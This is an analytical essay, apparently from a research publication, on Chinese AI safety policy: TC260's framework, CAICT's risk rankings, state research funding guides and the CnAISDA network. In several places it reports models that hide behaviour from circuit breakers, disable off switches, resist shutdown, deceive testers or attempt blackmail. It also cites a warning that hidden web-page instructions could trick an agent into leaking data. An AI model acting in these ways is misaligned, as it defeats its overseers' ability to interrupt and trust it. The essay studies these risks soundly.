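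The 2025 version is more specific, and engineers could already start building most of the measures it describes. It calls for a system of human control at critical stages that leaves the final decision to people, and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. A circuit breaker stops a machine automatically once it crosses a set limit, and one-click control lets an operator stop it by hand. According to Geopolitechs, the guidance for developers also covers ways to return to an earlier version of a model.

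These remedies work only if the model doesn't circumvent them. A circuit breaker fails if the model recognises the limit and hides its behaviour, and an off switch fails if the model has disabled it. TC260's box on autonomous behaviour describes early forms of both problems. The drafters conclude that such behaviour creates new challenges for keeping AI controllable and interruptible, and for making safety tests valid. This describes the research problems well. A better off switch would not settle how to build a capable system that accepts interruption, which is still an open research question.

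In the technical chapter of version 1.0, TC260 explicitly asked for more research and development in only one place, on ways to detect AI-generated content, with the stated purpose of dealing with "cognitive warfare". It also wanted AI systems to become more explainable and predictable. That could make loss of control less likely, since it is easier to correct a system whose reasoning we can follow, but TC260 proposed it as a remedy for opaque and unreliable outputs.

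Version 2.0 moved closer by recommending an AI safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer call AI safety measurement a relatively immature field everywhere, so building such a system would require research. But the assessments could cover any of the nearly thirty risks, including politically sensitive content.

The general principles of version 3.0 include a commitment to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The Chinese verb, *yanjiu* (研究), can mean scientific research, but officials also use it when they intend to consider a matter. Diplomats and lawyers could study such norms without running experiments, so the sentence is better evidence of interest in negotiation than of demand for technical work.

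### CAICT's medium-low ranking

In November 2025, CAICT published a report on AI safety that proposed an order of priority for risks, which the Framework lacks. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. A technology counts as mature if people already use it widely, and immature if it exists only as a prototype or an idea.

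| Priority | Risks that CAICT puts there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks already present in current systems, with no specific examples | Serious consequences and high likelihood |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term, immature technology |
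| Low | Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage, or risks of limited reach | Early stage or small scale |

Loss of control ranks below data leaks from chatbots, although CAICT considers it far more severe. Whether that ranking makes sense depends on how much weight severity gets. Suppose, for illustration, that a data leak does one unit of harm and has a 90 per cent chance of happening this year, while losing control of an advanced AI would do a million units of harm and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If we multiply harm by probability, the leak scores 0.9 and loss of control scores 100. With these harms, loss of control would score lower than the leak only if its probability were below about one in a million.

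CAICT's ranking therefore suggests that it either thinks loss of control is extremely unlikely for now or gives more weight to likelihood and maturity than to severity. The second explanation would be natural for a body that advises industry, because companies can already fix a chatbot that leaks data, but nobody can yet inspect an artificial general intelligence. But governments may need years to prepare for a very severe risk, and they would lose that time if they waited for the technology to mature before making the risk a priority.

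This ranking is the most direct statement of priority from a body close to the government. CAICT plays a central role in AI standards, safety tests and company commitments. Because it had to compare risks, it couldn't call them all important. Concordia AI's summary is credible because Concordia would have had more reason to leave out a low ranking than to invent one.

But it ranks governance measures, and the best order for research may be different. Detailed rules are a poor fit for an immature technology because regulators don't yet know what they would be regulating, but that same uncertainty can make the technology a good subject for research. CAICT itself said that loss of control deserves long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking also doesn't represent the views of the whole government, since the CAC or the science ministry might have ranked the risk higher.

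CAICT's January 2026 report on safety governance in industry sets no order of priority, but its structure suggests a view similar to the earlier ranking. CAICT includes the shutdown and blackmail experiments under current challenges, using them to argue that new abilities can make a model's behaviour uncontrollable. In the same chapter, it briefly notes that research on superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, is moving from theory into early practice. But it leaves the question of whether such AI would act in human interests to the last pages, in an outlook on the distant future. For the short and medium term, CAICT's first concern is the origin and authenticity of AI-generated content.

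On those last pages, CAICT also comes closer than the Framework passages to naming a research task. It calls for technical research on "safety by design", which means building safety into a system from the start instead of adding filters later. The research would cover theory, algorithms and system architecture, to prepare for AI whose agreement with human interests is highly uncertain. CAICT names no funder, deadline or test of success.

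### What the wording can and cannot settle

The text is good evidence that the drafters are paying attention to loss of control. They started with a single sentence about a distant future and, over two years, added a principle, an appendix, a set of emergency controls and descriptions of recent model behaviour, which is more than they needed just to keep the subject on the list. After version 2.0, Sheehan and Singer thought Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety language that had been mostly symbolic, but they judged that it still put development ahead of risk, in words and in practice.

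But longer passages take little effort to write, and they don't show how much anyone spends. They may also reflect a change in the technology rather than in Chinese priorities, and it is hard to tell which. AI agents became common between 2024 and 2026, so even an indifferent committee would have had to write more about them to keep its document up to date.

The Framework's wording should hardly change the odds between the three readings, because we would expect it under each of them. On the sincere reading, the drafters saw worrying test results and changed the text to match. On the diplomatic reading, the important words are those about consensus, because the principle on preventing loss of control also includes a call for international agreement, and the one before it promotes the new World AI Cooperation Organization. On the hedging reading, officials chose "attention and vigilance",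 monitoring and early warning because they want to be ready without committing themselves.

CAICT's low ranking of loss of control is more informative. CAICT would probably have ranked the risk higher if it wanted urgent research on it, and would have had little reason to publish a low rank if it mainly wanted to impress foreign governments. Hedging fits best, at least for CAICT, because monitoring and preparing for a severe risk that seems unlikely soon is essentially what hedging is.

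In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda even before Anthropic's powerful Mythos model appeared, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, and take the possibility of its escaping control seriously enough to plan for it. In the same article, Brian Tse of Concordia AI says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently.

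We can also test the hedging reading against CAICT's criteria, which give high priority to risks that are serious, likely and already present in current systems. TC260 now reports that some models resist shutdown and deceive their testers. A few refusals in a laboratory make the danger less speculative than it was when CAICT ranked it, though they do not make a catastrophe likely. If such reports multiply and CAICT's next ranking still puts loss of control below chatbots that leak data, timing alone will be a less plausible explanation for the low rank.

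The split between near and distant dangers matters for anyone tracing research funding. Work on "agents out of control" could mean access permissions, activity logs and secure test environments, all of which companies need to sell agents safely. It could also mean research into why a capable model resists correction. The Framework's principle covers both, and a ministry could fund the security work generously while spending almost nothing on the research into resistance.

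## What state funding calls ask researchers to do

A funding guide describes the work a ministry wants done, how many teams it will pay and what would count as success, so it usually shows which kind of agent safety the ministry is paying for. Four guides from China's central funders between 2024 and 2026 offer a little money for making AI models controllable and much more for making them accurate and useful in science. One research topic in the four guides concerns controllability, and none of the guides names deception, resistance to shutdown or loss of control.

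### How the money reaches researchers

Outsiders can see some kinds of Chinese research funding much better than others. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) will fund nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026), and scientists rather than officials propose the topics of most of them.

The NSFC also runs themed programmes. For these it publishes a guide listing research directions, and applicants have to say which one their project serves. In January 2026 it posted 17 "major research plans" in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to NYU Shanghai's staff notice *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026).

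The National Major Project on AI gives researchers less freedom. Its office writes each task and attaches numerical targets, all of which a project should cover, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). A team can apply to study deceptive models only if the office has written a task that fits.

Provinces and cities have similar programmes. State laboratories can also receive block grants, lump sums that a laboratory divides among its teams. Work funded this way needs no call, so outsiders learn of it only when the laboratory publishes or talks about it.

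Even open calls can be hard to find. In June 2026, NYU Shanghai told its staff to log in or write to the research office for the Major Project's full guide, though South China Agricultural University put the whole text online. The Major Project's office calls this batch "public projects" (公开项目), which implies there are others it doesn't advertise.

### The Major Project's call on AI for science

*新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), the office's guide to its first public batch of the year, lists six two-year tasks that together allow at most 43 projects.

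| Task | What the office wants | Most projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | AI agents that do research in nine fields, such as drug discovery and high-energy physics | 18 |
| 2.1 | Tools and datasets for ten scientific disciplines | 10 |
| 2.2 | Data collected automatically from major research facilities | 10 |
| 3.1 | Fast storage for scientific data | 1 |
| 3.2 | Programming tools for scientific computing on Chinese hardware | 1 |
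| 4.1 | Detection and repair of scientific hallucinations | 3 |

Only task 4.1 is about safety, and it accounts for 7 per cent of the projects. The office wants tools that catch invented citations, contaminated data, causal arguments that look consistent but contradict the science, and experiments that nobody could carry out. It also mentions tampering with outside tools, and errors that grow as several agents pass them along.

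To meet the targets, a toolkit must detect at least 90 per cent of false citations and correctly trace the source of data at least 85 per cent of the time. Repairs must reduce the average hallucination rate in the main uses by at least 15 per cent without any loss of general ability. The office plans to fund three teams to compete on this one problem, under what it calls a "horse-race system" (赛马制).

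The task's title includes the word "alignment" (对齐), which could mislead anyone who searches Chinese guides for safety terms. In AI safety, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend and stay under their control. The office means "mechanism alignment" (机理对齐), or agreement between a model's output and the way nature works. A model can have the second kind of alignment without any of the first. For example, a model that gave a correct recipe for a nerve agent would agree with chemistry, and a model that understood its own test perfectly could use that knowledge to deceive the testers.

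The toolkit must also detect and repair at least ten "new types of safety risk" (新型安全风险), but the office does not list them. A team could include risks such as agents exceeding their permissions, but it doesn't have to. Nearly everything else in the task concerns errors in scientific output.

Hallucinations are an ordinary concern for the state. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for AI models because of concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. CAICT had also placed present, likely risks of this kind above loss of control.

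The largest task, 1.1, is more revealing than the safety task. Up to 18 teams will build agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results, while a larger system schedules and coordinates them automatically. TC260 warns about agents with this kind of independence. The office asks for "safe operation" (安全运行) and limits on how the agents run, but its targets are a success rate of at least 95 per cent, a threefold gain in research efficiency, at least 30,000 users and at least five scientific breakthroughs. None of these targets measures whether a scientist can interrupt an agent or whether the agent stays within its permissions.

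Adding such a target would have taken little extra work. The teams will have working agents, test tasks and users, so the office could have asked them to report how often an agent ignored an order to stop. The omission is modest evidence against the sincere reading for this office. I think it is better evidence than the lack of a separate task on loss of control, because such a task would have been an odd fit for a call about scientific tools.

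The 7 per cent cannot represent the entire Major Project, because it comes from only the first public batch of one year, and that whole batch is about AI for science. It is also a share of projects, not of money, because the office gives no grant amounts. One storage system might cost more than three sets of software for checking citations.

The office requires applicants to bring at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan of central money, so the grant covers at most a fifth of a project. A drug company might contribute to an agent that finds new drugs, but it is much harder to think of a partner that would pay four-fifths of a study of why models resist shutdown, since the benefits would go to everyone. To get that kind of research, the office would probably have to relax the rule.

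### What the NSFC supports

The NSFC comes closer to frontier risk in its November 2024 special programme on data science and AI. NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"* (2024) lists weak governance and safety frameworks among the problems that led the NSFC to create the programme. Three of the programme's 12 topics are on AI governance and security. The NSFC planned to fund 10 to 15 projects with a total of 35 million yuan, or just under $5 million.

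Its larger plan on "explainable and generalizable" AI also sounds relevant, since engineers can more easily correct a system they understand. The table lists every research direction that touches on safety, alignment or interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) in the special programme and in the plan's 2025 and 2026 guides.

| Programme | Direction | Planned grant per project |
|---|---|---|
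| Special programme, 2024 | Evaluating trustworthy interaction between people and machines | 2–3 million yuan |
| Special programme, 2024 | Theory of built-in security and controllability in models | 2–3 million |
| Special programme, 2024 | Recognising generated content and aligning it with ethical values | 2–3 million |
| Explainable AI, 2025 | Theory of deep learning, including sudden changes during training | about 0.4 million |
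| Explainable AI, 2025 | How large models reason, and why new abilities emerge | about 0.4 million |
| Explainable AI, 2025 | More reliable reasoning through formal logic | about 3 million |
| Explainable AI, 2025 | Brain-inspired networks that are easier to explain | about 3 million |
| Explainable AI, 2025 | Explainable models of chemical reactions | about 3 million |
| Explainable AI, 2025 | Explainable diagnosis of rare diseases | about 3 million |
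| Explainable AI, 2025 | A new model design, with a study of why next-word prediction works | 8–12 million |
| Explainable AI, 2025 | Structural materials, partly with interpretable methods | 8–12 million |
| Explainable AI, 2026 | Explainable imaging at extreme scales | about 2 million |
| Explainable AI, 2026 | Theory of how neural networks change during training | 3–5 million |
| Explainable AI, 2026 | World models with limits on risky plans | 3–5 million |

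Of the topics in these guides, the one on built-in security and controllability most closely matches frontier risk. It could cover how to build a system that doesn't resist interruption, but it could also cover protection against hackers. The topic on ethical values is harder to classify because the NSFC pairs it with recognizing AI-generated content, a long-standing interest of the censors. If the NSFC spread the money evenly, the three safety topics would receive just under 9 million yuan in total, and the one on controllability would get about 3 million, enough for a single project.

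The explainable AI plan has a different purpose. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) includes poor robustness (systems failing when conditions change) and poor explainability among the basic problems to solve, and says that solving them should support China's dominant position in international competition. Most of the explainable systems it lists are for chemists, doctors or engineers who want to know why a model gave a particular answer.

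The 2026 guide, NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南*, includes a large project on why neural networks behave as they do in training. Researchers must explain sudden jumps in a model's error and when a model memorises examples or reasons. The answers would be useful to safety researchers, but the NSFC asks for them as advice on tuning large models. It also asks for a new design that outperforms the standard one after training on at least 30 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

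The same guide uses "alignment" for matching different kinds of medical data about a patient, such as tissue images and written diagnoses. It comes closest to safety in its project on world models, systems that predict how a scene will change. The NSFC wants a robot to plan within limits on risk and make safe decisions, and its predictions may break physical rules such as the conservation of energy no more than 5 per cent of the time. Meeting these requirements should help stop a robot from knocking things over, but would not address the possibility that a robot might understand an instruction and choose to ignore it.

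University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises a similar reading of the plan by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China. She saw the 2026 call as part of a long-term effort to bring AI into every branch of science, and noted that the individual grants were fairly modest. An earlier Concordia AI review of Chinese safety papers found that research on interpreting frontier models seemed more limited than other kinds, so the country's best-known funding for explainable AI may not have produced much of this research.

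The NSFC's plan also shrank, from 48–60 million yuan in 2025 to 22–30 million in 2026, if we multiply the number of projects by the size of the grants. The drop is weak evidence about safety, because neither year's guide had a direction on frontier risk. A better test is what follows the special programme, whose projects end in December 2026. A larger successor with another topic on controllability would be the kind of repeated, growing support we would expect if the frontier-risk language is sincere.

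### Local calls

In 2023 the local governments of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu issued measures to promote general-purpose AI, and some of these called for research into aligning it with human intentions, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). Beijing's measures also called for tests of model safety. Concordia AI thought they might become a template for national policy, since the city was home to almost half of China's large language models.

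Such measures set out what a city would like to see, but a funding guide is better evidence of what a government will fund. Hunan's guide for 2026, *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南*, lists the "built-in safety" of large models (大模型内生安全) alongside new model designs, machine reasoning and AI for science, without adding a description or target. A few lines later, it devotes whole paragraphs to a device that treats chronic pain by stimulating nerves, and specifies a required accuracy of 80 per cent.

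In Jiangsu's guide, *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南*, a task on industry-specific models ends by saying they should be "safe and trustworthy, compliant and controllable" (安全可信、合规可控). The task's first targets are for the amount of training data, gains in accuracy and a response time of 50 milliseconds or less. Party leaders similarly use the old formula about safe and controllable AI to describe a quality every system should have, and officials seldom say how to measure it.

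The 2026 guide for the joint funds of Beijing's science foundation (北京市自然科学基金) opens with subjects such as radio equipment and efficient AI for office work. Local funds like these generally serve local industry, so we wouldn't expect them to lead on a problem as general as loss of control.

### What scientists asked for

In its first survey of the field, in 2023, Concordia AI found no major state investment in safety research through NSFC grants or government plans and pilot projects. Sixth Tone reported this in January 2024 and added that a grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI, announced the month before, might signal a change. The special programme followed within a year. The published calls now show some state investment in safety research, though it is still fair to say that it isn't major. Concordia AI covered AI safety funding again in October 2026, in the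 thirtieth brief of its newsletter.

By then, several prominent Chinese scientists and executives had proposed how much of the field's people or money should go to AI safety. In November 2023 Lee Kai-Fu, a former president of Google China who had just started an AI company, proposed that at least a fifth of researchers work on it. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University suggested 10 per cent of capital. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan had already asked for a third of research budgets.

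These figures are shares of different things and were proposed partly with companies in mind. They are still useful because the people who proposed them are Chinese and well connected, so nobody can dismiss the standard as foreign. The Major Project's batch falls short of the lowest figure even if we count work on false citations as safety research. Neither the Major Project nor the NSFC sets any minimum in its guides.

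A minimum set at ten per cent of the NSFC's 2026 plan for explainable AI would be 2 to 3 million yuan, about the cost of one ordinary project in that plan, so a shortage of money can't explain why there is no minimum. The NSFC may not have thought of it, may have judged that another programme should pay, or may have had too few good proposals in earlier years.

### Comparison with Britain's Alignment Project

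The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, is a useful comparison because it pays for research on exactly this subject. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports 60 projects in the first round and £27 million in total funding. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which suggests that many more researchers would work on alignment if they had funding.

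At roughly nine yuan to the pound, £27 million is about 240 million yuan, nearly 30 times the 9 million or so that the three safety topics might get from the NSFC's special programme. Salaries are lower in China, so money buys more research there than the exchange rate suggests. Even if it bought twice as much, the £27 million would fund about 14 times as much research.

The Chinese grants are similar in size to the Canadian ones, but there are very few of them. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that Canadian projects in the scheme receive up to $165,000 a year, presumably in Canadian dollars. The NSFC's 2 to 3 million yuan over two years comes to about US$140,000 to US$210,000 a year and covers direct costs only.

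The £27 million fund includes money from Canada, Australia, charities and companies, with £5.6 million coming from OpenAI. The 9 million yuan is an estimate for part of one Chinese programme. The figures compare two calls and should not be used as a ratio of British to Chinese spending.

Counting alignment projects by title probably makes the Chinese total look smaller than counting them by content would. One British grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who want to make the training of AI models more predictable. The NSFC's 2026 project on training covers a similar subject and requires researchers to compare how at least three training methods behave. If the British grant counts as alignment research, some of the NSFC project arguably should too. However, Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether predictability helps people steer a model towards safer behaviour, while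 the NSFC asks for better training and a stronger model.

State funding calls matter more in China because private money for AI safety is scarce there. Nick Corvino's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, published by ChinaTalk, estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and says that independent safety work in China has "basically no money". Chinese charities operate under Party leadership and mostly support health and education, and foreign donors need a registered office or an approved Chinese partner. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that the available donation figures don't show how much reaches independent safety groups. Still, if Corvino is even roughly right, a Chinese alignment researcher whom the state turns down has few other sources of funding, whereas a British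 one can try a foundation or an AI company.

### Could the money be hidden?

People who think the frontier-risk language is sincere can reply that China funds safety research mainly through block grants and unpublished calls, which would explain why the public record is thin.

They are right that such money exists. Shanghai AI Lab has its own funded programme on safe and trustworthy AI. The Major Project's guide also refers to work outside the public batch. Successful teams must fit their results into larger systems under a "responsible unit" (主责单位) that the guide doesn't name, and the hallucination tools are to go into a "safe and trustworthy" service platform for scientific discovery. None of the six public tasks funds the building of that platform. So some money for *anquan* does appear to be out of public view, but in this case it is for trustworthy science.

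Block grants are also weaker evidence of a state priority than their size might suggest. Corvino notes that none of the large state-backed bodies with safety teams focuses mainly on safety, which competes for resources with their other work, and that CnAISDA, the national network, has no budget of its own. A laboratory director's decision to spend part of a lump sum on studying deceptive models is evidence of the director's priorities, and it tells us less about the ministry's than money reserved for that purpose would.

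A state has good reason to hide research on how AI might help people build biological weapons or break into power grids, because the findings could be misused and might reveal its own weaknesses. It has much less reason to hide a call for research on models that resist shutdown. Publishing the call would attract more applicants and please the foreign governments that keep asking whether China is serious about these risks.

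The reply also depends on more than a large hidden sum for safety. We are comparing loss of control with China's other AI goals, and those have hidden budgets too, probably much larger ones for chips and military uses. Suppose safety receives 5 per cent of the published money and half of all money is unpublished. If safety gets the same share of the unpublished half, its overall share is still 5 per cent. For its overall share to reach 10 per cent, safety would need 15 per cent of the unpublished money, three times its share of the published money. That is possible, but someone would have to give a reason for it.

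A stronger reply is that the NSFC may be funding frontier-risk research openly through its ordinary grants, for which researchers choose their own subjects and no themed guide lists them in advance. If one in a thousand of its 70,000 projects dealt with frontier risk, that would be 70 projects, more than the Alignment Project has funded. There could easily be dozens, and I expect there are at least some. They would matter a great deal for how much Chinese safety research gets done, but they would be weaker evidence of a state priority because the scientists chose the subjects.

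We can also check for hidden funding by looking at what researchers say. In early 2024 Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety research, partly because he couldn't get enough funding, especially from industry. Corvino heard similar things from people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, and he describes the PhD track as underfunded. These are only a few accounts, and Corvino's argument is mostly about independent groups. But researchers would receive any hidden money, so if there were a lot of it, more of them should have noticed.

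On balance, the reply explains why we can't put a figure on Chinese spending and makes a total near zero very unlikely. It does not explain why the office that set numerical targets for false citations set none for agents that ignore an order to stop. Some of the uncounted funding should also be traceable, since Chinese scientists usually name their grants at the end of their papers, even when outsiders never saw the programme's call.

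## Institutes, their staff and their budgets

A laboratory with a block grant can hire safety researchers without any ministry calling for their work, so its staffing may show a commitment that doesn't appear in the funding guides. CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, had no staff of its own in 2025. Safety researchers in China work for the network's members and for a few other bodies.

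### How China got its safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Some of China's best-connected AI experts then began to want one too, according to Singer and colleagues' account of what followed. In June 2024, Chinese speakers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference spoke favourably of the idea. Over the next few months, rumours spread, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions that looked like bids to become China's institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" in a speech at the United Nations in September, but the government itself announced nothing.

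DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* argues that China's delay in founding an institute at least partly kept it out of important technical discussions. It also suggests that officials may have held back because they feared the embarrassment of founding an institute that nobody then invited. If that is right, foreign recognition mattered a great deal to them, as the diplomatic reading would predict.

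The network finally appeared on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues give the event's title as "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". The organisers' account, the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), gives the event's theme as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", which doesn't mention safety.

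Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who heads a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, became the network's public voice. In Paris and in an English-language newspaper article, she presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes and said that it had government support. AI Frontiers reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planner, has since publicly confirmed that support. Other leading figures include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei, Yao's deputy at a Tsinghua computer science institute. The team is well suited to representing China abroad, but some of its members have been just as alarming at home. Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

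Eight institutions founded the network: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID is a surprising member because it has little connection to AI. It sits under the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration, or may represent industrial development as a balance to the safety experts. The second role would suit the network's Chinese name, which puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

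### What the network does

The English and Chinese versions of the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris also differ slightly. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls for early warning (预警) of such systems without mentioning thresholds. A threshold is more demanding, because somebody has to choose the level and then act when a model passes it. Both versions encourage countries to invest more in safety research.

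Four months after the launch, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, and its website existed only in English. AI Frontiers described the same situation in October 2025. The website's language is a small detail, but it suggests that CnAISDA was aimed at a foreign audience. An organisation that wanted to guide Chinese developers would surely have started with a page in Chinese.

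It is unclear whether CnAISDA has acquired staff or a budget since then. In July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure with more than 70 participants, including delegates from Britain, the United States and India and officials from foreign embassies. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) calls CnAISDA a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue, and does not mention employees or money. All the speakers it names came from Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Lab. CnAISDA may have a small secretariat by now, but its main work looked much the same as at its launch.

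The network has had some effect inside China. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it hosted the event's first plenary on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience at the network's panels had probably never come across subjects such as the technical verification of AI agreements. Informing these audiences may matter later, but it doesn't involve testing models now.

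In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues put the British institute's annual budget at £50 million and its full-time staff at more than 100. Its staff test companies' models for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, and study how a developer could make a rigorous case that a system is safe. At nine yuan to the pound, one year's budget is about 13 times the funding for the NSFC's entire 2024 special programme on data science and AI.

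But Britain is a high standard, and other countries don't meet it either. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks of existing organisations. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be difficult to control. CnAISDA's founding document does address existential risk, so its stated focus is closer than the French network's to that of the British institute. The choice of a network is therefore very weak evidence of how seriously China takes the danger.

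CnAISDA is a good channel for communication, but it matters more that nobody there seems to have the job of following up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* makes a similar point about talks between the US and Chinese governments. It argues that, without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

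### Where the safety researchers work

Before CnAISDA existed, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) looked for Chinese bodies that already did the kinds of work the British and American institutes do. It matched CAICT with model evaluations, TC260 with standards, BAAI and Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua with international cooperation, and Shanghai AI Lab with both technical work and cooperation. The table covers the main groups that do research or testing and adds information from later sources.

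| Institution | Backing | Safety work | Link to CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Industry ministry | Model tests, certificates, standards | Member; Wei Kai |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed | Technical research, tests for frontier risks | Member; Zhou Bowen |
| BAAI | Government-backed | Model tests, exchanges with foreign experts | Member |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Plays the part of a safety institute for the city of Beijing | Tests of Chinese models, audit tools for agents | Zeng Yi directs it |
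| Yao's institute at Tsinghua | University | Safety benchmarks, automated evaluation | Part of a member; Yao and Xu Wei |
| Xue's institute at Tsinghua | University | Policy research, conferences | Part of a member; Xue Lan |

We lack safety headcounts, budgets and job advertisements for all six groups, though some of this information may be public. This is a serious gap, because a group with a mandate to test frontier models could have five people or fifty. The groups' work so far is a less reliable guide to their size, but it does show what their employers want from them.

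CAICT is the institute best placed to make testing for frontier risks routine, because it answers to a ministry and companies want its certificates. On 10 February 2026 it released a new version of its safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the new version covers deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse for the first time. In 2025, CAICT published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks.

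Those tests are also a service that companies sign up for. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, developers register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. A developer that suspects its model would fail can presumably choose not to register. This gives CAICT a reason to employ testers, but they will tend to test what customers want certified.

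Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing appears to run safety tests on Chinese models, and in early 2026 it released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent then spreading quickly through China. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global* still names him as the institute's dean in July 2026. The city also gained a testing centre in spring 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). The centre's name puts data first, and the forum at its opening covered the trusted circulation of data as well as AI risks. The centre may do useful work on frontier models, but its existence is weak evidence that anyone has been hired for that purpose.

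Tsinghua probably has the most influential group. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, and Yao, Xue and Fu all work there. At the meeting in July 2026, Yao named loss of control over AI during long tasks as one of three main risks of frontier AI, and he presented his team's progress in automating safety tests. This is technical work by people who consider the danger real. But professors choose much of what they study, so the work is better evidence of Yao's priorities than of those of the ministries that support his university.

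### Whose anquan the standards group serves

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group for AI standards led by Zhou Bowen. Its name contains the word *anquan*, which can mean either security or safety. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026) calls it the Artificial Intelligence Security Standards Working Group, while Concordia AI calls it the AI Safety Working Group. Under either name, its mandate is to survey existing standards and their direction, propose a system of standards, and write them. TC260 had previously left AI to a group that also dealt with quantum computing, so the subject has gained some standing.

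Zhou has four vice-chairs. Zhang Zhen is from CNCERT, the national emergency response team for cybersecurity, and Sheng Xiaobao is from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Hou Yuanwei represents the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Wei Kai of CAICT is the only one from a body that mainly serves industry.

Three of the four vice-chairs therefore come from police or information security bodies. This is weak evidence that WG9 is mainly about hackers and political order, because TC260 is a cybersecurity committee and would probably have picked such people whatever it thought of runaway AI. Chinese security agencies' warnings about the AI agent OpenClaw in March 2026 are more informative. CNCERT warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking data, and that it might misunderstand its users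 or load malicious plug-ins. A week later the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-espionage, warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The agent's misunderstanding of its users comes closest to loss of control, and it was one of several items on CNCERT's list.

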